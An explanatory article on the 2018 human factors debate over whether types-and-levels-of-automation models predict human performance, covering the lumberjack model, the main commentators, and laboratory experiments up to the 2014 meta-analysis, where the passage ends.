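# The 2018 dispute over whether types-and-levels-of-automation models predict human performance

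## What the models say and how the dispute began

Human factors is the study of how people work with machines. Researchers in the field have long studied what happens to pilots, nurses and control-room operators when automation takes over part of their job. Since the late 1970s they have sorted automated systems by how much of a task the machine does. Since 2000 many have also sorted them by which part it does: gathering information, making sense of it, choosing an action, or carrying it out.

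Researchers disagree about whether a designer who knows how much of a task the machine will do, and at which stage, can forecast how well people will perform with it, including when it breaks down. Some think so, at least roughly. Others think the categories only label designs, and a few doubt that they label large working systems well. The disagreement became public in March 2018, when the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published an article by the engineer David Kaber with a set of replies.

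### From ten levels to four stages

Early advice on dividing work between people and machines took the form of lists. Paul Fitts and his colleagues published the best-known one in 1951. In these lists, people are better at judgement and inductive reasoning, and machines are better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly and precisely. A designer uses the list to assign each function to people or machines.

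In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were working at MIT on remotely operated undersea equipment, proposed a scale of automation. Sheridan later wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that they did so because many people at the time thought a system was either automated or it wasn't. The version researchers usually cite has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object before it acts. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if its own program calls for it at level 9. At level 10 it decides and acts without reference to the person.

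So a level of automation covers both how much of a function the machine does and how much say the person keeps.

Most of these ten levels concern the choice of an action. A machine that only collects readings, or only interprets them, has no obvious place on the scale. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with this by splitting a task into four functions, now usually called stages. A hospital system that watches over a patient can illustrate all four:

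- **Acquiring information.** The system alerts a nurse to an abnormal symptom.
- **Analysing information.** It combines that symptom with others into a diagnosis.
- **Selecting an action.** It recommends a treatment.
- **Carrying out the action.** An infusion pump delivers the drug.

Each stage has its own level, anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. At the analysis stage, the hospital system might list several possible diagnoses for the doctor, or it might choose one itself. The levels can vary more or less independently. A hospital could let the machine diagnose and leave the treatment entirely to the doctor, or it could have the doctor diagnose unaided and the machine pick the matching treatment. The types-and-levels model therefore describes a system with a profile of four levels rather than a single number.

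### Degree of automation

A profile is awkward for anyone who wants to compare two systems and ask which is the more automated. Researchers who study the effects of automation therefore collapse stage and level into one ranking, the degree of automation. It rests on three rules, each of which assumes that everything else about the two systems is equal:

- A higher level at the same stage counts as more automation. A hospital system that starts a treatment unless the doctor objects ranks above one that waits for approval.
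- A later stage counts as more automation. A system that helps choose the treatment ranks above one that helps only with the diagnosis.
- Higher levels combined with more automated stages count as more automation.

The rule about later stages is a convention, and it makes most sense when a system that automates a later stage also automates the earlier ones. A machine that recommends a drug has normally collected and interpreted the patient's readings already, so it does everything the diagnostic machine does and more. The rule fits less well for a pump that delivers whatever dose the nurse types in. The pump works at the last stage, but few people would call it more automated than a machine that diagnoses unaided.

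It also only lets a researcher rank systems from least to most automated, with manual work at the bottom, without measuring how far apart they are. The difference between the first and second systems may be far larger than the difference between the second and third.

This matters when stage and level pull in opposite directions. Suppose one hospital system reaches a diagnosis by itself and leaves the treatment to the doctor. A rival system only lists possible diagnoses, but it also suggests some treatments. Write 0 for manual, 1 for a low level and 2 for a high one:

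| | Acquiring | Analysing | Selecting | Carrying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| System B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

System A has the higher level at the earlier stage, and System B has a lower level at a later one. Adding up the numbers gives 4 for each, but this tie depends on counting a step in analysis the same as a step in selection. B scores higher, 5 to 4, if a step in selection counts double, while A scores higher, 6 to 5, if a step in analysis does. The three rules supply no such weights, so they cannot rank this pair or give a designer a forecast for choosing between them. Designers may well face such choices, since automating the diagnosis while keeping the doctor in charge of treatment is an obvious goal.

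### What the ranking predicts

The forecast most closely tied to degree of automation is the lumberjack model. Its name comes from a saying about trees, that the higher they are, the harder they fall. As Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, set it out ("DOA" is degree of automation), the model concerns what happens as the degree of automation goes up. It comes to four predictions:

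1. Routine performance improves. This is how well person and machine do the task together while the automation works.
2. Workload falls. This is the mental effort that the task demands of the person.
3. Situation awareness gets worse. This is the person's grasp of the current state of the system, what that state means and what will happen next.
4. Failure performance gets worse. This is how well the task goes when the automation fails. Researchers call it return-to-manual performance when the person has to take over by hand.

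A causal story connects them. A nurse whose system diagnoses and treats has less to do for each patient, and so can attend to other patients. If the nurse does so, the patient the machine is treating gets less of the nurse's attention. This causes no trouble while the machine works, but when it stops or recommends the wrong drug, the nurse has to take over a case that he or she has not been following. A nurse whose system only raised alarms would have made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, and so would know the case. Wickens and colleagues give a similar example from surgery. A more automated version of a system that helps surgeons navigate inside the body should improve speed, accuracy and workload while it works, but harm performance more when it errs.

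The predictions are comparative. The lumberjack model is supported only if people do worse after their automation fails than people whose failed system was doing less for them. Poor performance after a failure isn't enough by itself. A complete test therefore needs at least two degrees of automation, with measurements at each, both while the automation works and after it fails.

The predictions also give the direction of an effect but not its size, and a designer's decision can depend on the size. A common way to reason about automation is to compare its routine benefit with the harm from a failure multiplied by the probability of one. If a failure does 5,000 times as much harm as one trouble-free use does good, automating is worthwhile only if failures are rarer than about one use in 5,000. If the lumberjack model is right, the harm from a failure grows with the degree of automation. It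 might stay flat over most of the range and rise steeply near the top, in which case a designer could automate a good deal at almost no risk by stopping just short of the rise. Or it might increase at every step. The predictions only rank the degrees of automation, so the designer would also need measurements to tell which pattern holds.

### Describing, predicting and prescribing

People ask three different things of a types-and-levels model, and they often argue as though there were only one.

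People may want a types-and-levels model to describe a design, predict how people will perform with it, or prescribe what the design should be. "This system diagnoses automatically and leaves treatment to the doctor" is a description, and it is a good one if two people who examine the same system come up with the same profile. "Doctors who use this system will be slower to notice a wrong diagnosis than doctors who use a simpler one" is a prediction, which observation can show to be false. A model's predictive validity is how well it forecasts outcomes in cases that nobody used to build it. "Leave the choice of treatment to the doctor" is a prescription. It needs both a prediction and a judgement about what matters, such as how much harm a missed error does and how much delay a hospital will accept to avoid it.

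A model can serve one of these purposes well and another badly. A scale might sort systems neatly even though people perform no differently from one category to the next. A designer might still be undecided after a sound prediction that one option will work better in ordinary conditions and worse when something goes wrong.

The founding works had different aims. Critics complained that the 1978 scale gave no guidance on how to use it in design, and Sheridan replies in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the original paper was never meant to give any. The 2000 model was more ambitious. Parasuraman and colleagues offered it as "an objective basis for deciding which system functions should be automated", which is a prescriptive aim. They judged a proposed design mainly by its consequences for human performance, and then by matters such as the automation's reliability and the harm done if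 its decisions turn out badly. A designer who applies that test to a system not yet built has to predict how people will perform with it. The 2000 paper therefore takes on description, prescription and prediction, so a critic may fault it for failing at one while a defender has another in mind.

The same slippage runs through the 2018 papers. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, separates the taxonomy, the model and the theories behind them, so one can defend the predicted trade-off without defending every use of the categories. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, focus almost entirely on prediction, asking whether these models forecast performance well enough to help people who design complex plants. Other contributors were more concerned with prescription. Kaber (2019), summarizing the special issue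 in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, reports Neelam Naikar's view that levels describe who does what in a system, whereas a designer needs to know who could do what. He also reports that Mary Cummings sees no use for levels in design beyond classifying systems.

Kaber called for "descriptive" levels of automation, by which he meant an account of how people respond at each level, including their expected performance, workload and situation awareness. In the terms used above, he was asking for more detailed predictions, though the word "descriptive" can suggest a move away from prediction.

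### The exchanges and the people in them

The 2000 model appeared that May in a journal of systems engineering. Sheridan came to it from work on the remote control of machines, and Christopher Wickens from aviation and psychology. Fourteen years later, Wickens co-wrote a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, that tested the lumberjack predictions on 18 experiments. Linda Onnasch, an engineering psychologist in Berlin, was the lead author, and Dietrich Manzey, a professor of work and engineering psychology at the Technical University there, was a coauthor. Much of the later argument is about how widely the meta-analysis's findings apply.

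Kaber had worked on levels of automation since the 1990s, partly with Mica Endsley, who is well known for studying situation awareness. In December 2016 he gave a seminar at the University of Toronto and presented many of the ideas that went into his article. Greg Jamieson, an engineer at Toronto, asked if he could share a recording with his research partner Gyrd Skraaning, and Kaber agreed. Jamieson and Skraaning had a different kind of experience. They wrote that their view of automation came from twenty years of realistic simulator studies of process control, the kind of work that operators do in a nuclear power station.

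Citations of the same article differ by a year because several of the papers, including those by Wickens and by Jamieson and Skraaning, went online in 2017, while the printed issue, volume 12, number 1, is dated March 2018. It begins with a four-page *Preface to the Special Issue on Advancing Models of Human–Automation Interaction* (2018), followed by Kaber's article. The trade publication EE World announced the issue as relevant to makers of cars, trucks and drones, and quoted the commentators Sheridan, Cummings, John Lee and Evan Byrne. Endsley also replied, as did Naikar and Catherine Burns, who both drew on cognitive work analysis, a method that starts from the demands and limits of the work itself. Christopher Miller, Alex Kirlik and a team led by Matthew Johnson contributed too, and the issue included many more than two positions.

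The dispute then narrowed to the lumberjack model and moved to another journal, *Human Factors*. Jamieson and Skraaning published a study of nuclear plant operators there, first online in 2019. Wickens, Onnasch and Manzey, joined by Angelia Sebok, published a critique of it in the June 2020 issue. Jamieson and Skraaning's response, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), appears directly after the critique.

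One disagreement in 2020 was over what counts as an automation failure. Skraaning and Jamieson addressed it in a further article, *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, published in December 2024 in the journal that had carried the special issue. Fifteen commentaries followed, and then the two wrote a rejoinder.

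## The arguments for keeping or discarding the models

Parasuraman and colleagues hoped in 2000 to give designers an objective basis for deciding what to automate "and to what extent", but their model did not prescribe what to automate in any particular system. Any objectivity it offers comes from the evidence about human performance that a designer uses to judge a proposal. Where that evidence is thin or contradictory, the designer can use the model's terms to describe the options but has to choose among them by opinion.

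By 2018 even Kaber thought the evidence was contradictory.

### Kaber's case for finer levels

Kaber's *Issues in Human–Automation Interaction Modeling* examined the "presumptive aspects" of types and levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning, who answered it at length, agreed with much of its diagnosis. Experiments on levels of automation give inconsistent results. The models also presume that operators process information by taking in readings, interpreting them, deciding and acting, and Kaber doubted that this describes what operators do in complex systems. Trust in the machine and how well person and machine work as a team may also matter. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists other criticisms he discussed: that designers should not use some levels at all, that levels do not specify who is responsible for the outcome, and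 that they address the wrong design question.

Jamieson and Skraaning report that he kept the models, despite his criticisms, because they are "handy" and because researchers have nothing better to offer designers. As a remedy, he proposed a finer set of levels, each with a description of how people respond to it.

Dividing the levels more finely might help explain inconsistent findings. Suppose two laboratories each test a hospital system that recommends one treatment. In the first, doctors have to open the patient's results before accepting the recommendation. In the second, they can accept it with one click, and they miss more of the bad recommendations. The findings look inconsistent only because both laboratories report testing the same level of automation. Splitting that level in two would remove the inconsistency.

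Splitting categories has no natural stopping point, and if researchers go on long enough, every system gets its own category. Any result then fits the scheme, and nobody can use it to predict how people will perform with the next system. Jamieson and Skraaning raise this worry about a related move, in which researchers set up separate hierarchies for each stage or function and let levels change with circumstances. They fear that the field will drift towards a "descriptive theory of unique function allocation situations", and they doubt that more detail would make the predictions any more accurate.

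Kaber illustrated his proposal with cars. SAE International, an engineering society, publishes a scale of driving automation. Lecture slides from the University of Tsukuba summarize the 2014 version roughly as follows:

| SAE level | What the system does | What the driver does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controls either speed or steering | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Controls both | Does the rest and watches the road |
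| 3 | Does all the driving and watches the road | Takes over when the system asks, with enough notice |
| 4 | Does the same, and carries on if the driver ignores a request | May take over |
| 5 | Drives in any conditions a human driver could handle | Nothing |

According to EE World, Kaber's Level 3 would give the driver a larger role in navigating, monitoring the surroundings and the system, and intervening.

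The change affects predictions of driver performance. Under the SAE definition, a driver at Level 3 could be reading when the request to take over arrives. That driver has had little to do and must work out what is happening on the road. Under Kaber's definition, the driver has been watching all along, has had a higher workload, and should take over more quickly. A forecast about "Level 3" is of little use unless it is clear which of these drivers it concerns, so the extra detail is justified here.

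A level of automation is descriptive in Kaber's sense only if drivers behave as it specifies. Kaber raised this problem in a 2019 talk, where he set the driving posture that Tesla's owner's manual calls for beside a picture of what people may really do, and asked, "Who actually does this or will do this?" The question also applies to his own Level 3, in which drivers watch the road. If they stop watching once the car steers well, the level describes their duty rather than their behaviour. Someone has to observe drivers and record what they do to make the level descriptive.

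Kaber's talk also considered change over time, which levels of automation leave out. He sorted road hazards into three groups: simple, frequent ones that early automation such as adaptive cruise control can handle, a middle group that drivers can handle if they take over, and some extremely complex ones that neither can currently handle. Drivers who leave the simple hazards to the car get less practice and may become worse at handling the middle group. If they lose that skill faster than engineers can automate the middle group, then for a while neither drivers nor automation will handle those hazards well. Kaber sees this as a paradox, because each step in automation is an improvement.

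Researchers could test this useful hypothesis by following drivers for several years. But on Kaber's account, a driver who bought a Level 2 car last month has different skills from one who has had the same model for five years, even though both cars are at the same level. To forecast how takeovers will go, a descriptive level would therefore have to include the driver's history as well as the division of work, and each such addition increases the data that Kaber's scheme requires.

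### Whether the data can exist

Jamieson and Skraaning think the field will never collect that data. They cite Harold Price, who in 1985 reviewed methods of function allocation, which means deciding which jobs go to people and which to machines. Price objected that these methods required a great many measurements of human performance, which designers would then have to adapt to each new system. "Such data do not now exist, and they probably never will," he wrote. Three decades later, Jamieson and Skraaning find that he was right. They would like more data, but they don't expect the human factors community to find the resources to gather it.

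With three levels of automation at each of the four stages, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible profiles. With five levels, there are 625. Testing 20 people on each profile would require 1,620 participants for the first scheme and 12,500 for the second, and more if the experimenter also varied the task, the type of failure or the operators' experience. Researchers might be able to recruit that many students, but not that many licensed reactor operators.

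A theory is supposed to spare researchers from testing every combination. If outcomes follow the degree of automation, researchers can test a few well-chosen profiles and draw some conclusions about all the others that the ranking can order. Price objected to methods that need quantities, such as an operator's response time or number of errors under given conditions, but the lumberjack predictions concern only which of two designs will do better. His argument therefore seriously weakens Kaber's plan, which Jamieson and Skraaning liken to a set of look-up tables, but has much less force against the simpler claims that Wickens defends. Those claims still need some evidence from the type of work where a designer means to use them, but gathering it would not require 12,500 people.

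Kaber gave a partial answer in his talk. For a detailed design, he would take projected outcomes from earlier versions of the system or from benchmarking, then update the description of the level with the new system's results once it is in service. This seems workable for products that change gradually. A carmaker revising its lane-keeping system has records from the last one, and the drivers and roads are much the same. But Price's complaint was about new conditions, and a control room in which one crew runs several reactors for the first time has no predecessor to provide data. The method is weakest for designs that differ most from earlier ones, where a designer most needs a forecast.

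Jamieson and Skraaning's second, more sweeping objection rests on a view they share with Charles Perrow (*Normal Accidents*, 1984), that complex technological systems differ from simple ones in kind and not just in degree. The behaviour of a complex system emerges from how its parts interact, and they call such systems "essentially unpredictable". They prefer to work inductively, by building prototypes, testing them in realistic settings, and drawing design principles from the results.

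In its strongest form, this objection would also rule out the critics' own method. A principle drawn from one plant is useful only if it holds at the next, and saying that it will hold is a prediction. The critics could make the weaker claim that lessons from realistic trials carry over to similar plants better than a general scale of automation does. That is plausible and fits how engineers often work, but it is also a claim about which approach predicts better, so testing it requires comparing the two.

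### Faulty concepts or missing facts

More data might not help. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 1963 article in the *Journal of Applied Psychology*, in which N. Jordan thought that when a scientific discipline gets stuck despite hard work, the probable cause is "the use of faulty concepts" rather than ignorance of the facts. Jordan gave the allocation of functions as an example. Jamieson and Skraaning suspect that levels of automation is another faulty concept, because they see no systematic flaw in the methods of the experiments.

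Price's and Jordan's points are hard to reconcile, though. It is hard to know that the models have failed without the data needed to test them, and if there is enough data to show that they have failed, missing data can't be the main complaint. Jamieson and Skraaning come close to admitting this in their conclusion, where they write that the failure in operational settings is "as likely attributable to faulty concepts as to insufficient facts". This treats the two explanations as equally likely, which is a good deal weaker than Jordan's "probably".

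They can avoid the difficulty by separating two bodies of evidence: quite a few laboratory experiments, most of them with students, and very few studies of professionals doing their own jobs. Jamieson and Skraaning concede that the 18 laboratory experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis support useful predictions about simple work, but they argue that the predictions fail in complex work.

That saves the argument but weakens it, because concepts that let a researcher predict how students will do on a laboratory task can't be entirely faulty. It would be more natural to say that they have limits, as many useful theories do, and to look for those limits. Perrow's difference in kind would explain a sharp limit between the laboratory and the plant, but Jamieson and Skraaning borrow that idea without testing it in their commentary. Another possible explanation is that experts compensate for bad automation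 in ways that students can't, which would hide the effect without removing it.

Kaber had described the modelling of levels as still in its infancy. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that this is a "65-year old infancy" and ask what further reason anyone could need to think about giving up.

The count of years starts in 1951 with Fitts's list, which had no stages and did not rank designs by degree of automation. In 2018 that list was 67 years old, Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale was 40, the four-stage model was 18, and the meta-analysis that pooled tests of the lumberjack predictions was four. Sheridan says in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that he and Verplank never meant their scale as design guidance. The four-stage model dates from 2000, so nobody could have tested it in 1963 or in 1985, when Price wrote.

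A fairer version of the argument starts from an assumption all of these schemes share, that one can divide work into functions, assign each to a person or a machine, and predict from that division how well the whole will go. If the assumption is faulty, so is every revision since 1951, and it's reasonable to be impatient with another. Jamieson and Skraaning may have this in mind, since they treat Fitts's list and levels of automation as a single tradition. But the argument then needs evidence against the assumption itself, and the tradition's age isn't evidence against it. Fitts's list could have failed for reasons that don't apply to the stage model, which should be judged on how well its own forecasts did from 2000 to 2018.

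### Discarding a theory with nothing to replace it

Kaber also argued for keeping levels because the field has no substitute. Jamieson and Skraaning took their subtitle from his warning against throwing the baby out with the bathwater. They call his argument false and add that it hinders the search for something better. A critic who shows that a theory doesn't work is not obliged to propose another.

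The critics are plainly right that an inaccurate theory does not become true just because it is the only one available.

Designers, however, have to make decisions in the meantime, so the lack of an alternative matters to them. Suppose a designer must choose which of two designs operators will handle better in a failure. A coin toss would be right half the time. A model that is right 60 percent of the time is poor but still worth consulting, because using it takes almost no time or money. Now suppose that testing prototypes of both designs with operators would give the right answer 80 percent of the time. If the designer skips the test because a respected model has already provided an answer, relying on the model has done harm, even though it is more accurate than a coin toss.

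The argument depends on what designers would do without the models. Kaber seems to think they would guess. Jamieson and Skraaning think they would use prototypes and simulator trials. They also ask whether anyone is confident enough in the models to encourage their use where safety is at stake. Both views are probably true of some designers. A weak guide is useful early in a project, when there is nothing to try out and there are dozens of options to narrow down, but it would be a bad basis for certifying a reactor's control room.

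The special issue also partly undercut the premise by including several alternatives. Cummings proposed extending an older model that sorts behaviour by whether it relies on skills, rules or knowledge. John Lee recommended analysing the whole network of people and machines around a piece of automation. Kaber later matched these and other methods to the phases of a project, from first concept to disposal, and placed levels of automation in the early phases. He noted that some of the methods were still under development, so a designer who abandoned levels for one of them in 2018 would have been replacing a method whose record was disputed with one that had only a short record. Jamieson and Skraaning didn't recommend such a replacement either. They warned that models built around a single idea, such as trust or teamwork, would again narrow designers' options.

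Part of their case comes from design work rather than from failed predictions. While developing ideas for running highly automated nuclear plants, they had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate automated agents, each in charge of a component or subsystem, or with one agent that represents them all. They also had to decide whether one crew member should talk to the automation in private or the whole crew should hear the exchange. Research on levels gave them no useful guidance on either question. They argue that the levels tradition makes it look as though designers can adjust only how much the machine does.

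This is a fair criticism of the tradition's influence, though it doesn't show that any prediction is false. A theory of how engine size affects fuel use doesn't help someone decide where to put the steering wheel, which becomes a problem if people use the theory as though it covered the whole car.

Jamieson and Skraaning write forcefully but ask for something modest. Their subtitle is "Why we might consider throwing the baby out with the bathwater", and they conclude that researchers must be willing to "at least consider rejecting the theory" if the evidence from safety-critical and production-critical work doesn't support it. They suspect it's too late to save the concept, but they formally ask only that the field take the evidence into account, which a defender of the models could agree to without conceding anything.

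### How Wickens and Endsley defend the models

Wickens defends the trade-off between automation's routine benefits and the harm from its failures. He says that both simplifying and elaborating the trade-off can meet some of Kaber's concerns about using it in design. The two approaches help with different problems.

A simpler scheme helps designers who can't place a system in a detailed one. Slides from NASA, for example, reduce the four stages to two, working out what is going on and deciding what to do about it. They describe the level at each stage as how much of the person's mental and physical work the automation replaces. Two people are more likely to agree on where a system belongs in a scheme like this than in one with 81 profiles.

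Elaborating the models deals with cases where people's responses don't change smoothly as automation increases. Kaber, summarizing Wickens's commentary, says the models need both kinds of change to account for these discontinuities. For example, the ranking rules can't order the two hospital systems, one that diagnoses by itself and a rival that lists diagnoses and suggests treatments. If the harm from failures jumps at the point where a machine starts to recommend actions, the elaborated model would forecast more harm when the rival fails, because only the rival is past that point. A designer could use that forecast, and an experimenter could show it to be wrong.

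Another elaboration in the NASA slides is that transparency, meaning how well the automation lets people see what it is doing and why, can reduce the harm from a failure by supporting situation awareness. This is sensible, but whenever operators cope well with the failure of a highly automated system, defenders of the model can say that the system must have been transparent. The elaborated model can be refuted only if researchers rate the transparency of each design before they see how the operators perform. The same applies to any other condition that Wickens or anyone else adds.

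Endsley's defence gives levels of automation a smaller role. She had already set out a wider model, human–autonomy system oversight, in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). It starts from what she calls the automation conundrum: as designers add autonomy to a system and make it more reliable and robust, the people overseeing it become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over when needed. The model brings together research on situation awareness, monitoring, trust and the trouble people have when they are "out of the loop", meaning no longer taking part in controlling the system.

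Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, treats the level of automation as one of several design choices. The designer decides how much to automate, on a scale from fully manual operation, through aids for carrying out tasks and making decisions, then supervisory control, to full autonomy. The designer also decides which functions to automate and when, since the level for a given task can change as needs change. The interface is another choice, and it affects whether the operator can keep up with what the automation is doing.

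Endsley's conundrum resembles the lumberjack model, but it also accounts for reliability, which a ranking by degree of automation does not. For example, two hospital systems that choose treatments unless the doctor objects might have the same level of automation at every stage, even though one errs every week and the other once in three years. Doctors will probably watch the first closely and hardly glance at the second, so they are more likely to miss the rare error. If Endsley is right, level alone cannot predict performance when automation fails, and some of the inconsistency that bothered Kaber may come from experiments that used automation of differing reliability.

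That makes her position easier to defend than Wickens's but harder to test. An experiment in which the level of automation made no difference would count against the claim that it usually does, but Endsley could attribute the result to the interface, reliability, or how the operators divided their attention. Price's complaint also applies to her wider model, since a designer who wants to use it to make a forecast needs data on every one of those factors and on how they combine. The model works well as a checklist for a design team, but it's less clear that the team can use it to predict how a particular design will turn out.

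### Sheridan, Miller, Burns and Johnson

Sheridan, who contributed to both founding works, argued in his commentary that a science of function allocation for system design may be unachievable. EE World quotes him as expecting the overall design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error". He was already familiar with this doubt. *Can The Allocation of Function Between Humans and Machines Ever be Done* (Sheridan, Hancock and colleagues, 1998) summarized a debate he had organized and chaired the year before, on the motion that such allocation can never be rational. Harold Van Cott and Richard Pew spoke for the motion, and David Woods and Peter Hancock spoke against it. Price, whose remark about missing data Jamieson and Skraaning would later quote, cochaired the debate.

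Sheridan was writing about the overall design of large systems, and his argument does not make him a convert to the critics' side. A person can believe that nobody will ever calculate the right design for an air traffic control centre and still believe that controllers tend to do worse after a more automated aid fails. But Sheridan's view does conflict with the hope he and his coauthors had expressed 18 years earlier for an objective basis for choosing what to automate.

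Miller objects to the idea of levels itself. He argues that people and automation share work in ways that vary continuously and in many respects at once, and that any scheme of levels divides this variation into blocks and treats everything within a block as the same. His example is an e-mail filter. A typical filter moves some messages to a junk folder without notifying the user, marks others as doubtful, and lets the rest through for the user to judge. The user may have written some of the rules. No single level describes all of this, even for the one stage of selecting an action. An average level for the whole filter would also hide detail that matters for prediction, since a user who misses an important message probably misses it because the filter moved it without notice.

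According to Kaber, Miller accepts that levels can bring out some causal relationships. Leaving out detail is harmless when the detail is irrelevant, but Miller argues that researchers don't yet know which details are irrelevant, so they need better models before they can define good levels. Kaber wants better models too, but hopes to reach them by refining the levels. Neither order is obviously right. Scientists often start with crude categories, without a finished theory, and revise them as results come in. They have to be willing to make those revisions, though, and a scale is hard to revise once an industry has written it into a standard.

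Burns agrees with Kaber but thinks human factors research is falling behind the technology. In *Automation and the Human Factors Race to Catch Up* (2017) she calls for richer models, more complex laboratory studies and field studies of people at work, and sees an opportunity in the huge amounts of data that can now be collected. This is the most direct reply in the issue to Price, who thought the data would never exist. Cars and control rooms may end up supplying it by automatically recording what their users do.

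Such records have two weaknesses as evidence about levels. First, people choose when to use automation. If drivers switch on lane-keeping mainly on clear motorways, they will have few crashes with it, possibly because of the roads rather than the automation. Second, failures are rare. If automation fails once in 5,000 uses, a researcher needs about half a million recorded uses to see 100 failures, and these will be of many different kinds. A popular car can easily provide that many uses but a nuclear plant can't, so Burns's answer will probably help driving researchers long before it helps Jamieson and Skraaning.

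Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich make a different complaint, that levels yield a prediction only once someone has two designs to compare. Levels can then help evaluate the designs, but they don't help anyone come up with one. Their own method, coactive design, starts from interdependence, meaning what the person and the machine each need from the other to do their parts. Kaber includes coactive design among the methods that can show what a team should automate.

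Their description of levels is accurate, since the lumberjack predictions are defined as comparisons. Whether that is a defect depends on the stage of the project. Designers spend much of their time choosing between options they have already sketched, and a reliable forecast before anyone has built anything would save a lot of money. They would still have to think of the options, and analysing interdependence may suggest one they had not sketched, such as a design in which the hospital system shows the doctor which symptom it found hardest to explain.

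### What each side would count as success

Some of the disagreement comes from different standards. Kaber wants a tested link between each level and what people do at it. Jamieson and Skraaning quote him as saying that descriptions researchers can't connect to observed performance "have little import" for design. A model would meet his standard if a designer could look up a level and find roughly how operators will perform, how hard they will work and how much they will know, both in normal conditions and when something goes wrong.

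Wickens's trade-off requires only that the more automated of two designs usually do better in routine use and worse when the automation fails. Endsley's model would succeed if teams that considered all of its factors produced systems that people could oversee and take over, even if the level of automation alone predicted little. Johnson's team would want a method to lead designers to arrangements they wouldn't otherwise have found.

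Jamieson and Skraaning look for forecasts that hold for trained professionals in safety-critical and production-critical work, and for help with questions that arise in designing systems for that work. They give no figure for how often a forecast must be right.

A made-up result shows how far apart these standards are. Suppose researchers make 20 comparisons with professional operators, and in 15 of them the operators of the more automated design do worse after a failure. Guessing would get at least 15 right only about one time in fifty. Wickens could reasonably claim support for the lumberjack model. Jamieson and Skraaning could answer that a plant designer cannot know whether the next control room will be like the 15 or like the five, and that a wrong forecast there could have serious consequences. Kaber would presumably want to find out what the five had in common and give them a level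 of their own.

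## Laboratory experiments and the 2014 meta-analysis

Most empirical comparisons between degrees of automation come from laboratories, where students learn a simplified control task and run it for a few hours. An experimenter can give each group a different degree of automation, remove it at a planned time and see which group struggles. The 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 such experiments, a few of them with participants other than students, and its averages are the main quantitative evidence for the lumberjack model. The interpretation of those averages depends heavily on how the individual experiments worked.

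### Two experiments

Endsley and Kiris published an early laboratory experiment in 1995. Their participants worked on a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that uses reasoning to give advice. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, describes the five conditions. With no automation, people decided and acted alone. With "decision support", the system made suggestions. Under "consensual AI", it decided and acted, but only if the person agreed. Under "monitored AI", it acted unless the person vetoed the action, and under full automation the person did nothing.

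Then the expert system failed and people had to decide unaided. Those who had relied on it took longer to decide, and slower decisions were associated with low situation awareness. Gawron also charts the percentage of correct responses before the failure, which was highest with manual control and lowest with full automation, and treats it as a measure of performance. The responses were more likely answers to situation awareness questions, because the meta-analysis gives this experiment a strongly negative score for situation awareness and no score for routine performance. If so, the experiment tested only the drawbacks of automation.

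Performance losses didn't rise steadily with the degree of automation either. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that the group that lost the most speed had worked with consensual action implementation, the middle condition. The lumberjack model would predict the greatest loss at full automation.

Manzey and his coauthors ran a longer experiment of their own. They trained 56 engineering students to look after a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. It mostly runs itself but develops faults such as a leaking valve. The student has to find the cause, send the right repair order, and control the affected part by hand for the minute that the repair takes. There were four groups of 14:

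- The manual group had no aid.
- The diagnosis group had an aid that named the fault.
- The recommendation group had an aid that named the fault and listed the steps to take.
- The implementation group had an aid that did all this and also carried out the steps once the student approved.

Everyone worked by hand in the first and last of five 40-minute blocks. Three of the groups had their aid in blocks 2 to 4.

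While the aid worked, the results fitted the lumberjack model. The implementation group took about 21 seconds to send the correct repair order, compared with 28 seconds for the diagnosis and recommendation groups. It also kept the oxygen level in range better and reported the largest drop in workload. All three groups got the same diagnosis at the same moment, so students in the implementation group apparently checked it less before accepting it.

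At the end of block 4 the aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the first time. Six students in the diagnosis group followed it, as did seven in the recommendation group and five in the implementation group. Only one student in the manual group got that fault wrong. Having an aid therefore made a large difference, but the experimenters detected no effect of the degree of automation. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to refute it, so neglect doesn't fully explain the errors. Manzey and colleagues suspected that these 11 had looked at the readings without taking them in.

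In block 5, the degree of automation mattered somewhat. Students in the diagnosis and recommendation groups controlled the oxygen level better than they had in block 1, presumably through practice, while the implementation group did slightly worse. The lumberjack model predicts such a difference, but it appeared on only one of three measures. The significant result came from comparing the implementation group with the other two combined, and Manzey and colleagues called the indications weak. Block 5 also followed a short break, so it probably tested how well students had kept up a skill more than how they coped with a sudden failure.

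An earlier experiment with essentially the same simulation had the opposite result. Lorenz and colleagues found in 2002 that people whose aid acted by itself unless they vetoed it did better after losing the aid than people whose aid only recommended actions. The first group had spent more time checking the aid's diagnoses. But the veto period also gave them a fixed interval to check, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more automation from that of more time.

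### How the meta-analysis scored each experiment

The individual experiments were small and their results mixed, so it made sense to pool them. Onnasch's team searched databases, journals and conference proceedings from 1990 onwards and asked colleagues for unpublished reports. They found 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation on at least one relevant measure.

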